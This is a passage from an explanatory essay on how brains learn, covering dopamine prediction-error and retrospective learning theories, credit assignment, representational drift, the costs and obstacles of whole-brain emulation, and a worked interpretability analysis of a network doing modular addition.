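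These examples are a serious objection to the idea that the brain's recipe is short. Lillicrap and Kording hope that its innate part will be simple enough to understand, and they note that the genome limits its size. But the genome can hold 150,000 times as much information as a hundred lines of code, which come to perhaps 40,000 bits. Even if only a small part of the genome concerns the brain, that part could specify many specialised circuits like the fly's compass, along with innate drives such as hunger and the fear of predators. Drives determine what counts as a reward, so a copy with the right learning rule but the wrong drives would learn different things from the same experiences.

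*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a small "genome" can produce a network that works before it learns anything. The researchers took a network for recognising handwritten digits, with about 600,000 weights, and trained a second network, 322 times smaller, to generate those weights. The small network received binary labels for two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. The large network it produced was 94% accurate with no further training, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% for a fully trained network. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance.

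A short set of wiring rules can therefore encode a particular skill, at least for an easy task. But the digit "genome" gave no head start on recognising pictures of clothes, and a network starting from it learned that task slightly more slowly than one starting from random weights. The compression was also only 322-fold, far short of 600,000-fold.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

Neuroscientists know most about the part of the recipe that concerns rewards. It draws on temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. The learner estimates V(t), the total reward it can still expect at time t:

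V(t) = expected value of [r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …]

Here r(t) is the reward received during step t, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner doesn't have to wait for the whole total before correcting its estimate. It can compare each estimate with the next one:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

The prediction error, δ(t), is the reward just received plus the new estimate of future reward, minus the old estimate, V(t). The learner then adds α × δ(t) to V(t), where α is the learning rate.

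Suppose a light comes on without warning and a drop of juice, worth 1, arrives two seconds later. Divide the wait into two one-second steps, set γ to 1 and α to 0.5, and start both estimates at 0. On the first trial, the only error comes with the juice, and it raises the second step's estimate to 0.5. On the second trial, the juice causes an error of only 0.5, but the estimate also jumps from 0 to 0.5 halfway through the wait, and that error raises the first step's estimate to 0.25. On the third trial, the light itself causes an error of 0.25, because nothing predicts the light and the estimate before it is still 0.

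| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error halfway | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Then the juice fails to arrive | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Dopamine neurons in monkeys follow much the same pattern as the outer columns of this table. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from single neurons while monkeys learned to touch a lever for fruit juice when a light appeared. At first, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice would have arrived, more than a second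 after the light.

This is one of the few cases in mammals where researchers can connect all three of Marr's levels. The task is to predict reward, temporal-difference learning is a proposed algorithm, and dopamine neurons appear to carry its error signal. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* reports mouse data suggesting that dopamine neurons compute this error from the signals of one type of neuron in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. The theory assumes that the brain separately tracks each moment after the light, but in 1997 Schultz and his colleagues knew of virtually no evidence about how it might do so.

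A later version of the theory explains why dopamine neurons differ from one another. Suppose a cue is followed by a reward of 1 on half of trials and by nothing on the rest. Ordinary temporal-difference learning settles on the average, 0.5. If a neuron weights positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones, its prediction settles at 0.75, where a reward adds 3 × 0.25 and its absence subtracts the same amount, 0.75. A neuron with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. Together, many neurons with different biases can represent the whole range of possible rewards.

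In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) looked for these differences in mice given drops of liquid in seven sizes, chosen at random. When the drop was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired above their normal rate and 10 fired below it. Under the original theory, the neurons should all have signalled that the drop was better than expected, or all signalled that it was worse. Neurons that gave more weight to positive errors also needed larger drops to raise their firing, as the new version predicts. The idea came from AI research, where it had already improved artificial networks' performance.

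### A rival account of dopamine

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that dopamine doesn't signal temporal-difference errors at all. They proposed that animals learn by looking back. When a reward arrives, the animal checks which cues came before it more often than chance would produce. It can then work out how often a cue leads to a reward:

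P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If an animal gets 100 cues and 10 rewards, and every reward follows a cue, the backward probability (that a cue came before a given reward) is 100%. The forward probability (that a reward follows a given cue) is 100% × 10/100, or 10%. In this account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn what causes it.

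The two accounts predict the same results for most of the classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the predictions should differ. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times. Their dopamine response grew, whereas a prediction error should be largest at the beginning and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The researchers also looked for an error that moves backwards from the reward to the cue, as in the table's middle column, and didn't find it. Another group had reported such a shift. In another test, two cues came before each reward, and the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. All the mice learned, although the temporal-difference model predicted that they would not.

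All eleven results favoured the new account over the standard version of temporal-difference learning. But the older theory's predictions depend on how the modeller divides a task into steps, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a different division might fit their data. This flexibility makes the older theory hard to refute.

Later tests have produced mixed evidence. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) gave mice rewards in addition to those that followed a cue. The original cue produced less licking and less dopamine when the extra rewards came without warning, but neither changed when a different cue preceded them. The original cue did not precede the extra rewards in either case, so learning by looking back from rewards to earlier cues should have weakened its link to reward in both. *What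 dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the study, argues that the results fit temporal-difference errors once a model includes the animal's beliefs about what is happening in the task.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found evidence favouring the retrospective account. Mice learned that a tone predicted sugar water after an average of 94 trials when the trials were a minute apart, but after only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. Both groups needed about an hour and a half of training, despite the roughly tenfold difference in the number of trials. The retrospective model explains why the learning rate, α, grows in proportion to the time between rewards. In temporal-difference models the modeller chooses α, and nothing requires it to grow this way.

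*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, then tested how animals lose a memory. Mice learned that two tones predicted sugar water, then heard the first without reward until they stopped responding to it. When the rewards returned, these mice relearned within a few trials, so the memory had survived. Other mice went through the same procedure but also received rewards after the second tone. They relearned the first tone as slowly as they had originally learned it, and 40% never relearned it. Rewards that arrived without the first tone seem to have erased its link to reward, as the retrospective account predicts. Suppressing dopamine neurons during those rewards protected the memory.

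The dispute is unresolved. The two 2026 studies are strong evidence against simple temporal-difference models, but they come from the laboratory that proposed the alternative, and Qian's result is still evidence against that alternative. Both sides agree that dopamine helps control learning and that its release depends on past rewards. Someone copying a brain would need to know the exact learning rule, because the wrong one could make the copy take ten times as many trials to learn, or keep memories that an animal would lose.

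### Which synapses should change

Even a complete theory of dopamine would leave the harder problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each synapse contributed to a result. Dopamine neurons send much the same signal to a huge number of synapses. A burst can indicate that something went better than expected, but not which synapses were responsible.

Artificial networks solve this problem with backpropagation. Suppose an output neuron should have an activity of 5 but reaches 6, an error of +1. Neuron A connects to it with a weight of 3, and neuron B with a weight of −1. Backpropagation multiplies the error by each weight, which gives +3 for A and −1 for B. The signs mean that A should have been less active and B more active, so the algorithm adjusts the connections onto A and B in those directions. It then treats +3 and −1 as the errors of A and B and repeats the step for the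 neurons that feed them, and so on back to the input.

A broadcast signal would be the same for A and B, although they need opposite changes. Neurons could still learn from it by trial and error, varying their activity at random and keeping the variations that preceded good results. But when millions of neurons vary at once, each one's effect on the result is very hard to detect.

Neurons have no obvious way to carry out backpropagation. The error has to travel backwards using the same weights as the forward signal, but chemical synapses carry signals in one direction, and a separate return path would need matching strengths. Neurons would also need a way to represent negative errors, since firing rates can't be negative. An artificial network can finish computing its answer before it sends errors back, but a brain receives new input all the time, which could get mixed up with the returning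 errors.

Theorists have proposed several ways round these obstacles. In feedback alignment, which Lillicrap helped to develop, errors return through fixed random connections. This works surprisingly well on small tasks because the forward weights gradually change until the random feedback pushes them in roughly the right direction. It has worked much less well on large image-recognition tasks. In predictive coding, which treats the cortex as predicting its own input, separate neurons at each level signal the errors. Each synapse then changes to reduce the errors near it, and under some conditions the changes closely match those of backpropagation. To learn this way, the brain would need such error neurons, wired precisely to the neurons whose activity they correct.

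Another group of proposals relies on the shape of pyramidal neurons. These cells receive much of their feedback from higher areas on dendrites far from the cell body, and much of their sensory input closer to it, so one cell could keep the two kinds of signal apart. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* describes a network in which each neuron learns from the difference between its dendritic signals before and after a teaching signal arrives. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes a model in which the dendrites calculate the error by subtracting inhibition by nearby cells from excitation by higher levels. The model draws on experiments showing that feedback from the cortex guides learning in the hippocampus, where electrical spikes in distant dendrites trigger the changes.

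A model that learns well only shows that a method could work. Testing whether brains send different teaching signals to different neurons requires knowing which way each neuron ought to change, and nobody knows this in an ordinary task. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by choosing two intermingled groups of four or five pyramidal neurons in a mouse's cortex and making rewards depend on their activity, so they knew whether more activity in a given neuron would help or hurt. They found signals in the dendrites related to reward and error, and the sign of these signals depended on the neuron's role in the task.

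This is the most direct evidence so far that cortical neurons receive individual teaching signals, which a single broadcast of dopamine could not provide. It fits the dendritic proposals well, but it doesn't establish how the brain calculates the signals, because feedback alignment and predictive coding also give different neurons different errors. The task also had a very short path from neuron to reward, whereas backpropagation is most useful when many layers lie between them.

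### Neural codes that drift

Developers usually stop changing a network's weights when training ends, but a brain's synapses keep changing. A neuron's responses can also keep changing after an animal has mastered a task, although neuroscientists long assumed they would settle down. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes an influential experiment in which Laura Driscoll and her colleagues recorded from the parietal cortex of mice that could already run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Over days and weeks, individual neurons gradually changed which part of the maze they responded to most. A program trained to interpret one day's activity did worse on recordings from more distant days.

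Researchers call this representational drift and have found it in the hippocampus and in areas that handle sight, sound and smell. Some of it may come from changes in the animal's behaviour, such as how it samples a scene. But *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* tracked the position, speed and forces of mice in a maze and concluded that changes in behaviour didn't explain the drift. Neural activity changed about equally at every position in the maze.

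Explanations of drift differ on whether it is useful. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* lists several. Storing new memories may unavoidably disturb old patterns, or a network may slowly move towards patterns that use fewer active neurons. Or many patterns of activity may serve a task equally well, and random changes in synapses may carry the network from one to another, which would be degeneracy within a single animal over time. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes a mechanism in which synapses don't change.

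Drift makes it harder to copy a particular brain, because a recording made weeks before the tissue is preserved may no longer match its wiring. A copy that keeps learning would also need whatever keeps an animal's behaviour steady while its neurons' responses change. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* examines how other neurons might still decode drifting activity, but nobody has established how they do so in a living brain.

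## Copying a human brain without understanding it

Researchers could try to copy a brain, including everything it has learned, without knowing how it learns. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap set out how this might work. Researchers would preserve a brain, scan its structure, infer from the scan how each part behaves, and simulate all the parts together on a computer. They wouldn't need to know how the parts work together to recognise a face.

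Nobody yet knows how much detail such a copy would need. The 2008 roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on whether the copy had to include only simple neurons or a great deal of chemistry as well. By 2024 the supercomputer El Capitan could do about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, which is 1,700 times the lowest estimate and roughly one 600-billionth of the highest.

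### What has improved since 2008

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field seventeen years after the roadmap. They estimate that neuroscientists can now collect data from living neurons about a hundred times faster. Calcium imaging, for example, went from recording a few thousand neurons at once to about a million. In people, researchers have so far recorded only about 100 neurons at once from a single probe, during brain surgery and usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

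Mapping has also become much cheaper. The first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. The largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but the original release included only 104 that people had proofread.

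Computers can now run models with as many neurons as a human brain. Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated the wiring from brain scans divided into cubes 3 millimetres across, which hold about 2 million neurons each on average, then tuned the model to match a person's functional MRI signals. The model therefore doesn't copy the connections of a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

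### From fly to mouse to human

The amount of data depends mostly on the brain's volume. To trace the thinnest fibres, a microscope has to divide the tissue into cubes, or voxels, about 10 nanometres across. A millimetre is 100,000 times longer, so a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels. The best electron microscopes use 91 beams at once and can sustain about 200 million voxels a second. The table applies these figures to three brains. Its last row assumes that a full recording needs 200 measurements a second from every neuron.

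| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume (mm³) | 0.04 | 500 | 1.2 million |
| Voxels | 4 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Storage, at 2 bytes a voxel | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte | 2.4 zettabytes |
| Imaging time for one microscope | 2.3 days | 79 years | 190,000 years |
| Measurements a second to record every neuron | 28 million | 14 billion | 17 trillion |

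A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but its brain is 12,500 times larger because its neurons are bigger and have longer branches. Twenty microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years. Imaging a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 microscopes, though Zanichelli and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate of 30,000. Advanced electron microscopes cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, so 19,000 would cost between about $10 billion and $190 billion. The project would be enormous, but it is physically possible, and dead tissue can be preserved, so imaging could continue for as long as there was funding.

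The largest recordings of neural activity in mouse cortex collect about a million measurements a second. Recording the whole mouse brain would take 14,000 times as many, and a human brain 17 million times as many. Faster microscopes wouldn't close the gap, because brain tissue scatters light, which limits imaging of single cells to the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. No known method could record every neuron in a living human brain, so an emulation of one would have to get most of its data from dead tissue.

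### What a mouse connectome would cost

At $100 per neuron, the price for larval zebrafish, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. The price would have to fall to about $14 per neuron for a mouse connectome to cost less than $1 billion, and to $1.16 for a human one to cost $100 billion.

Mouse neurons are much harder to trace than those of small animals, so the true starting point is worse. In an essay for Asimov Press, Maximilian Schons, who led the report, describes a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a mouse brain. Imaging the brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to correct the software's tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, more than 95% of the total. The project would take up to 17 years.

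In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a system that learned from thousands of corrected neurons what real ones look like. When the tracing software proposes to join two fragments, PATHFINDER judges whether the result has a plausible shape. It raised proofreading speed 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic microns an hour, which implies an earlier speed of about 800. A mouse brain contains 500 billion cubic microns. If proofreaders earn $10 an hour, the cost is

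- at the old speed, 500 billion / 800 × $10 = $6.3 billion
- at the new speed, 500 billion / 67,200 × $10 = $74 million

The first figure is close to the bottom of the Wellcome range, so the two estimates agree fairly well. At the second figure, proofreading would cost less than imaging. But PATHFINDER achieved its speed on high-quality images from one kind of microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that it still has to be shown to work on other data.

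The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers use viruses to make neurons produce different combinations of up to 18 marker proteins. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations. That is enough to help software match the two ends of a broken fibre, though too few to give every mouse neuron a unique combination. In a test on mouse hippocampus, the markers made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

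Schons now expects the first mouse connectome to cost between $100 million and the low hundreds of millions, and later ones tens of millions each. Multiplying by 1,000 gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome at current equipment prices. Yet he suggests that a complete human emulation, including the modelling, might cost tens of billions by the late 2040s. That would require prices to keep falling, and he allows for a tenfold error in the cost and a delay of 20 to 50 years.

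### Turning a picture into a working part

The images from a finished scan would show the size and position of each synapse, but a simulation requires data on how strongly the receiving cell responds, how quickly the response fades, and how it changes when spikes arrive close together. For the copy to learn, the simulation also needs the rule that governs lasting changes in the synapse.

Researchers have made the most progress with synaptic strength. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the signals between neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the tissue with an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. This supports estimating a synapse's strength from its size, but a copy of the brain would need other numbers as well.

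A common model of short-term changes, named after Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram, shows what size can miss. It treats a synapse as having a store of transmitter that runs down with use and then refills:

response = A × U × R

Here A is the response if the synapse released its whole store at once, R is the fraction of the store that remains, and U is the fraction of that remainder that each spike releases. Suppose one synapse has A = 1 and U = 0.5, and another has A = 5 and U = 0.1. Both give a response of 0.5 to the first spike. If two more spikes follow before the stores can refill, the first synapse gives 0.25 and 0.125, while the second gives 0.45 and 0.405. A modeller who correctly inferred the strength of a single response from each synapse's size would treat the two as identical.

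Molecular labels could supply some of the missing numbers. The receptors at a synapse largely determine whether it excites or inhibits and how long its effect lasts. AMPA receptors respond quickly to glutamate, NMDA receptors respond more slowly, and GABA receptors usually inhibit. Labels for ion channels could help estimate a cell's conductances. Electron microscopes show almost none of these proteins, but expansion microscopy can reveal them. Researchers attach fluorescent antibodies to chosen proteins and soak the tissue in a gel that swells, making synapses large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope.

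One version, called LICONN, enlarges tissue about 16-fold. Its developers labelled SHANK2, a protein found at excitatory synapses, and gephyrin, found at inhibitory ones, so they could tell whether a synapse was excitatory or inhibitory, which fly modellers have to guess. Another group labelled more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain. Nobody knows how many labels an emulation would need, and Schons concedes that it could be hundreds.

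Labels would also help with degeneracy. Nobody can work out a crab's conductances from its rhythm, but counting the channels directly would avoid that problem if the counts were accurate and researchers knew what each channel does.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with worms, fish and flies to learn how to convert molecular labels into numbers. Researchers would record and perturb an animal's neurons, scan the same animal with the labels, and train a model to predict each neuron's behaviour from its structure. If the model worked on animals that weren't in its training data, they would apply the method to mammals.

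Copying a brain without understanding it is a sensible plan, but small errors could ruin the result. The models of the fly's compass lost their accuracy when every connection weight changed by 1%, and no microscope measures synapses that precisely. Living brains probably correct such errors, so an emulation may also need the rules they use to do it, and a still image doesn't show those rules.

### The argument over understanding

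Supporters of copying think that to replicate a brain, it is enough to know how each kind of part responds to its inputs and how the parts connect. The economist Robin Hanson argues for this in *The Age of Em*. One argument for this view is that neuroscientists can study one type of cell at a time in a dish, whereas nobody knows how to begin explaining most of what a human brain does.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that copying a human brain without understanding it is much harder than it looks, and he doubts that anyone could get such a copy to work. He still agrees that researchers should map a human brain. He would even like to be wrong about this, because he worries about dangerous AI, and a copy that nobody understood would be hard to turn into something more powerful.

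One of his examples is the release of milk. While a baby suckles, neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood. Someone who understood the purpose could program this in an afternoon, but Gareth Leng and other researchers spent decades working out how the cells produce the pulses. Their 2008 model had to include neurons that release two chemicals from their dendrites, which textbooks describe as only receiving signals. The researchers knew exactly what behaviour they had to reproduce, whereas someone copying the brain without knowing about the pulses would have no reason to look for the missing chemistry.

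In another example, an animal that feels sick a few hours after eating a new food will avoid that food in future. Researchers have found molecular changes in the cortex that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste and last three to eight hours, which may be how the brain connects the food with the sickness. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would be baffled by the results. Byrnes adds that many receptors set off chains of reactions inside the cell, rather than opening a channel, and that these reactions can change almost anything about the cell, including which genes it uses.

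He also questions whether there are fewer kinds of part than kinds of circuit. In the thalamus, for example, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its signal from a dendrite. If the brain contains many such oddities, copiers may have as many things to study as reverse engineers do. Byrnes thinks the number of distinct circuits can't exceed the low thousands, because about 20,000 genes have to specify the whole body. But the same genes also have to specify every kind of part, so this argument limits the number of kinds of part too.

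His main point is that until a simulation behaves correctly, its builders have only a bad model and don't know how to fix it. If they knew what a part was for, they could judge whether leaving out a detail mattered.

This seems half right. Builders can detect an error without understanding the circuit, as long as they have recordings to compare with the model. For example, recordings from real flies showed that the sense of smell was faulty in the fly model that included the nerve cord. Finding the cause is harder. Weakening one class of neuron made that model's activity normal, but this doesn't prove that activity stays low in a real fly because those neurons are weak.

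Builders could also find out by experiment which details matter. For instance, they could model a fly with and without peptides and see which version better predicts what happens when someone silences a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this strategy for small animals, where it would answer much of Byrnes's objection, although the tests would have to last for hours to detect effects like the one behind taste aversion. The strategy would help less with details peculiar to human brains, because nobody can do the experiments on them.

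### Does the worm count against copying?

Byrnes also cites the worm *C. elegans*, which nobody has emulated even though it has only 302 neurons. He admits that the example isn't decisive, because people who know the worm well disagree with him. David Dalrymple worked on Nemaload, an attempt between 2011 and 2013 to use light to work out the worm's nervous system. He remains hopeful about a large project to emulate a human brain.

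Schons replies in Asimov Press that nobody has yet collected the data needed to emulate the worm. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second and twists its body into loops that tracking software can't follow. Even the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of their neurons.

This is a good defence of the method but not evidence that it works. The worm model's failure would be strong evidence against copying only if researchers had measured every neuron's responses and the model had still gone wrong. The defence is less reassuring for human brains, because nobody expects to get the missing recordings from them.

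Some supporters of uploading would copy a brain without first understanding its biology. They would film a mouse in a laboratory full of sensors and train an artificial network to make a virtual mouse behave like the real one. A second network would then learn to predict the first one's weights from scans of the mouse's brain. The first step would produce a simulation with the same ambiguity as the worm-driven fly. For the second step, researchers would have to both film and scan many mice. Even at Schons's price for later connectomes, scanning a hundred mice would cost billions of dollars.

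Researchers also disagree about whether matching every part's inputs and outputs would be enough for a copy to have experiences. According to *Biostasis*, a roadmap for research on preserving people and perhaps reviving them, some think it would be, while others think the computer's own components would have to interact as the brain's do.

### What neuroscientists expect

Copying a person from dead tissue can work only if the tissue still holds that person's memories. *Structural brain preservation* gives some reason to think it does. In some operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients' long-term memories and personalities are largely intact afterwards. Long-term memory must therefore be stored in something more durable than ongoing electrical activity. Short-term memories are probably less durable.

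*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain physically stores long-term memories. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections between neurons and in synaptic strengths, rather than in finer molecular details. But only 46% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static map of a brain, even one that showed every biomolecule, and 32% disagreed.

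The survey then asked about an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions, with chemicals that fix its structure followed by storage at very low temperature. The median answers were

- a 41% chance that the brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories;
- a 40% chance that someone could in theory build an emulation with the animal's long-term memories, using recordings only from other members of its species; and
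- a 62% chance if researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells.

The middle figure is the relevant one for people, because nobody can record a whole human brain in enough detail. It is surprisingly close to the first figure, given that rebuilding all of an animal's memories should take far more information than decoding a few. Answers to the first question clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few neuroscientists held a view near the median. Memory specialists gave a lower median than the others (30% against 50%), but the difference could have been due to chance.

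Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group replied, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to finish. Some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation". The survey is better evidence that neuroscientists disagree than that the true probability is near 40%.

The median respondent gave even odds of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. Schons forecasts a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years and a human perhaps by the late 2040s. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents about a copy whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original's. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not have any one person's memories. Such a composite could also fail the way averaged crab circuits do.

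## A small trained network whose algorithm was recovered

The main obstacle to copying a brain is missing data. Artificial networks don't have this problem, because anyone who trains one can read all its weights. But the network's algorithm is still unknown at first because, as with Thompson's circuit, nobody designed the parts. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. One of its clearest successes is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which analyzes in detail a network that adds two numbers.

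### The task and the network

The network adds modulo 113. It receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the correct answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17. Clocks work the same way with 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind large language models. It receives the two numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 50 comes after 49. It converts each symbol into a list of 128 values, called an embedding. Four attention heads then mix the two embeddings in proportions that depend on the numbers. Next, 512 neurons each compute a weighted sum of the result and output that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last weights convert the neurons' outputs into a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and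 the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began getting nearly all the unseen pairs right too. This delayed improvement, which researchers call grokking, meant that the weights now contained some general method of adding.

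### How the network adds 50 and 80

The method places the numbers around circles, each with 113 equally spaced positions. At frequency k, each number n sits n × k steps round from the start. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

At frequency 14, the number 50 is 700 steps (14 × 50) around a 113-step circle, which is six full turns plus 22 steps, so it sits at position 22. The number 80 sits at position 103. Adding the positions gives 125, which is one full turn plus 12 steps. Modulo 113, 50 + 80 is 17, which also sits at position 12, so adding angles on the circle gives the same result as adding modulo 113.

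The embeddings store each position as a cosine and a sine, which are its coordinates on the circle. If A is the angle for the first number and B the angle for the second, two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of their sum:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

At frequency 14, the number 50 has a cosine of 0.34 and a sine of 0.94, and 80 has a cosine of 0.85 and a sine of −0.53. The identities give a cosine of 0.79 and a sine of 0.62, which are the coordinates of position 12.

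The last weights compare this position with that of each candidate answer c. If C is the candidate's angle, a third identity gives

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C

The result is 1 if the candidate is at exactly the right position and lower if it is anywhere else. The network adds up the results for its five frequencies:

score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the two numbers, Σ_k sums over the five frequencies, and 2π is a full turn in radians. The trained network gives some frequencies more weight than others, but the table weights them equally.

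| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, 25 scores almost as high as 17 because it is only one position away, but at frequency 35 it is nearly on the opposite side of the circle. Only 17 gets the maximum score at all five frequencies. The next-highest totals are 2.59 each, for 1 and 33. A network with a single frequency could also rank 17 first, but by such a small margin that slight errors might change the answer.

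### Four kinds of evidence

Other methods of adding give the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues looked for this algorithm in the network's weights and activity.

They began with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were prominent in the embeddings, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The activity of the attention heads and neurons also rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed.

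The second kind of evidence came from the weights that turn the neurons' outputs into scores. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55%. When the researchers used the ten patterns to read the neurons' activity, the cosines and sines of A + B that the identities predict accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in those readings. The formula for the score, with a fitted weight for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

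For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula involving a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. Replacing all 433 with their formulas did not change the network's accuracy.

Finally, they removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, an error measure that is 0 for complete confidence in the right answers and about 4.7 for guessing evenly among the 113 possible answers. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%. They repeated the test on four networks trained from different random weights, each of which used its own three or four frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than guessing, and removing everything else again lowered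 it by at least 70%.

These tests are much more informative than the lesions in the microprocessor study because Nanda's team had a theory of which parts of the computation should matter and which should not.

The theory also let the researchers track changes during training that the network's accuracy did not show. They measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, or without them. The adding algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance improved suddenly only when weight decay, a part of training that keeps weights small, removed the memorised answers. The researchers still could not predict when this would happen.

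### The missing step

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) pointed out a gap in the 2023 explanation. The trigonometric identities require multiplication, but each neuron only adds its inputs and sets negative totals to zero. Nanda and colleagues had shown that the right products appear in the neurons' activity, but not how the neurons produce them.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, filled this gap for a simpler network that has no attention and adds modulo 23. Each neuron's output contains the right signal along with errors that depend on where its wave starts. The waves start at evenly spread points, so most errors cancel when the network adds hundreds of outputs together, but some remain. For 5 + 9, the right answer is 14, but by their formula 10 and 18 (twice 5 and twice 9) also get raised scores, a little under half as high.

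After training, the researchers replaced the neurons' cut-off rule with one that squares the total, and the network still got every answer right. With a rule that cubes the total, accuracy fell to 4%, about the same as guessing. This is because the cancellation leaves only the part of a neuron's response that is the same for positive and negative totals. Cubing has no such part, since it gives a negative total the opposite output.

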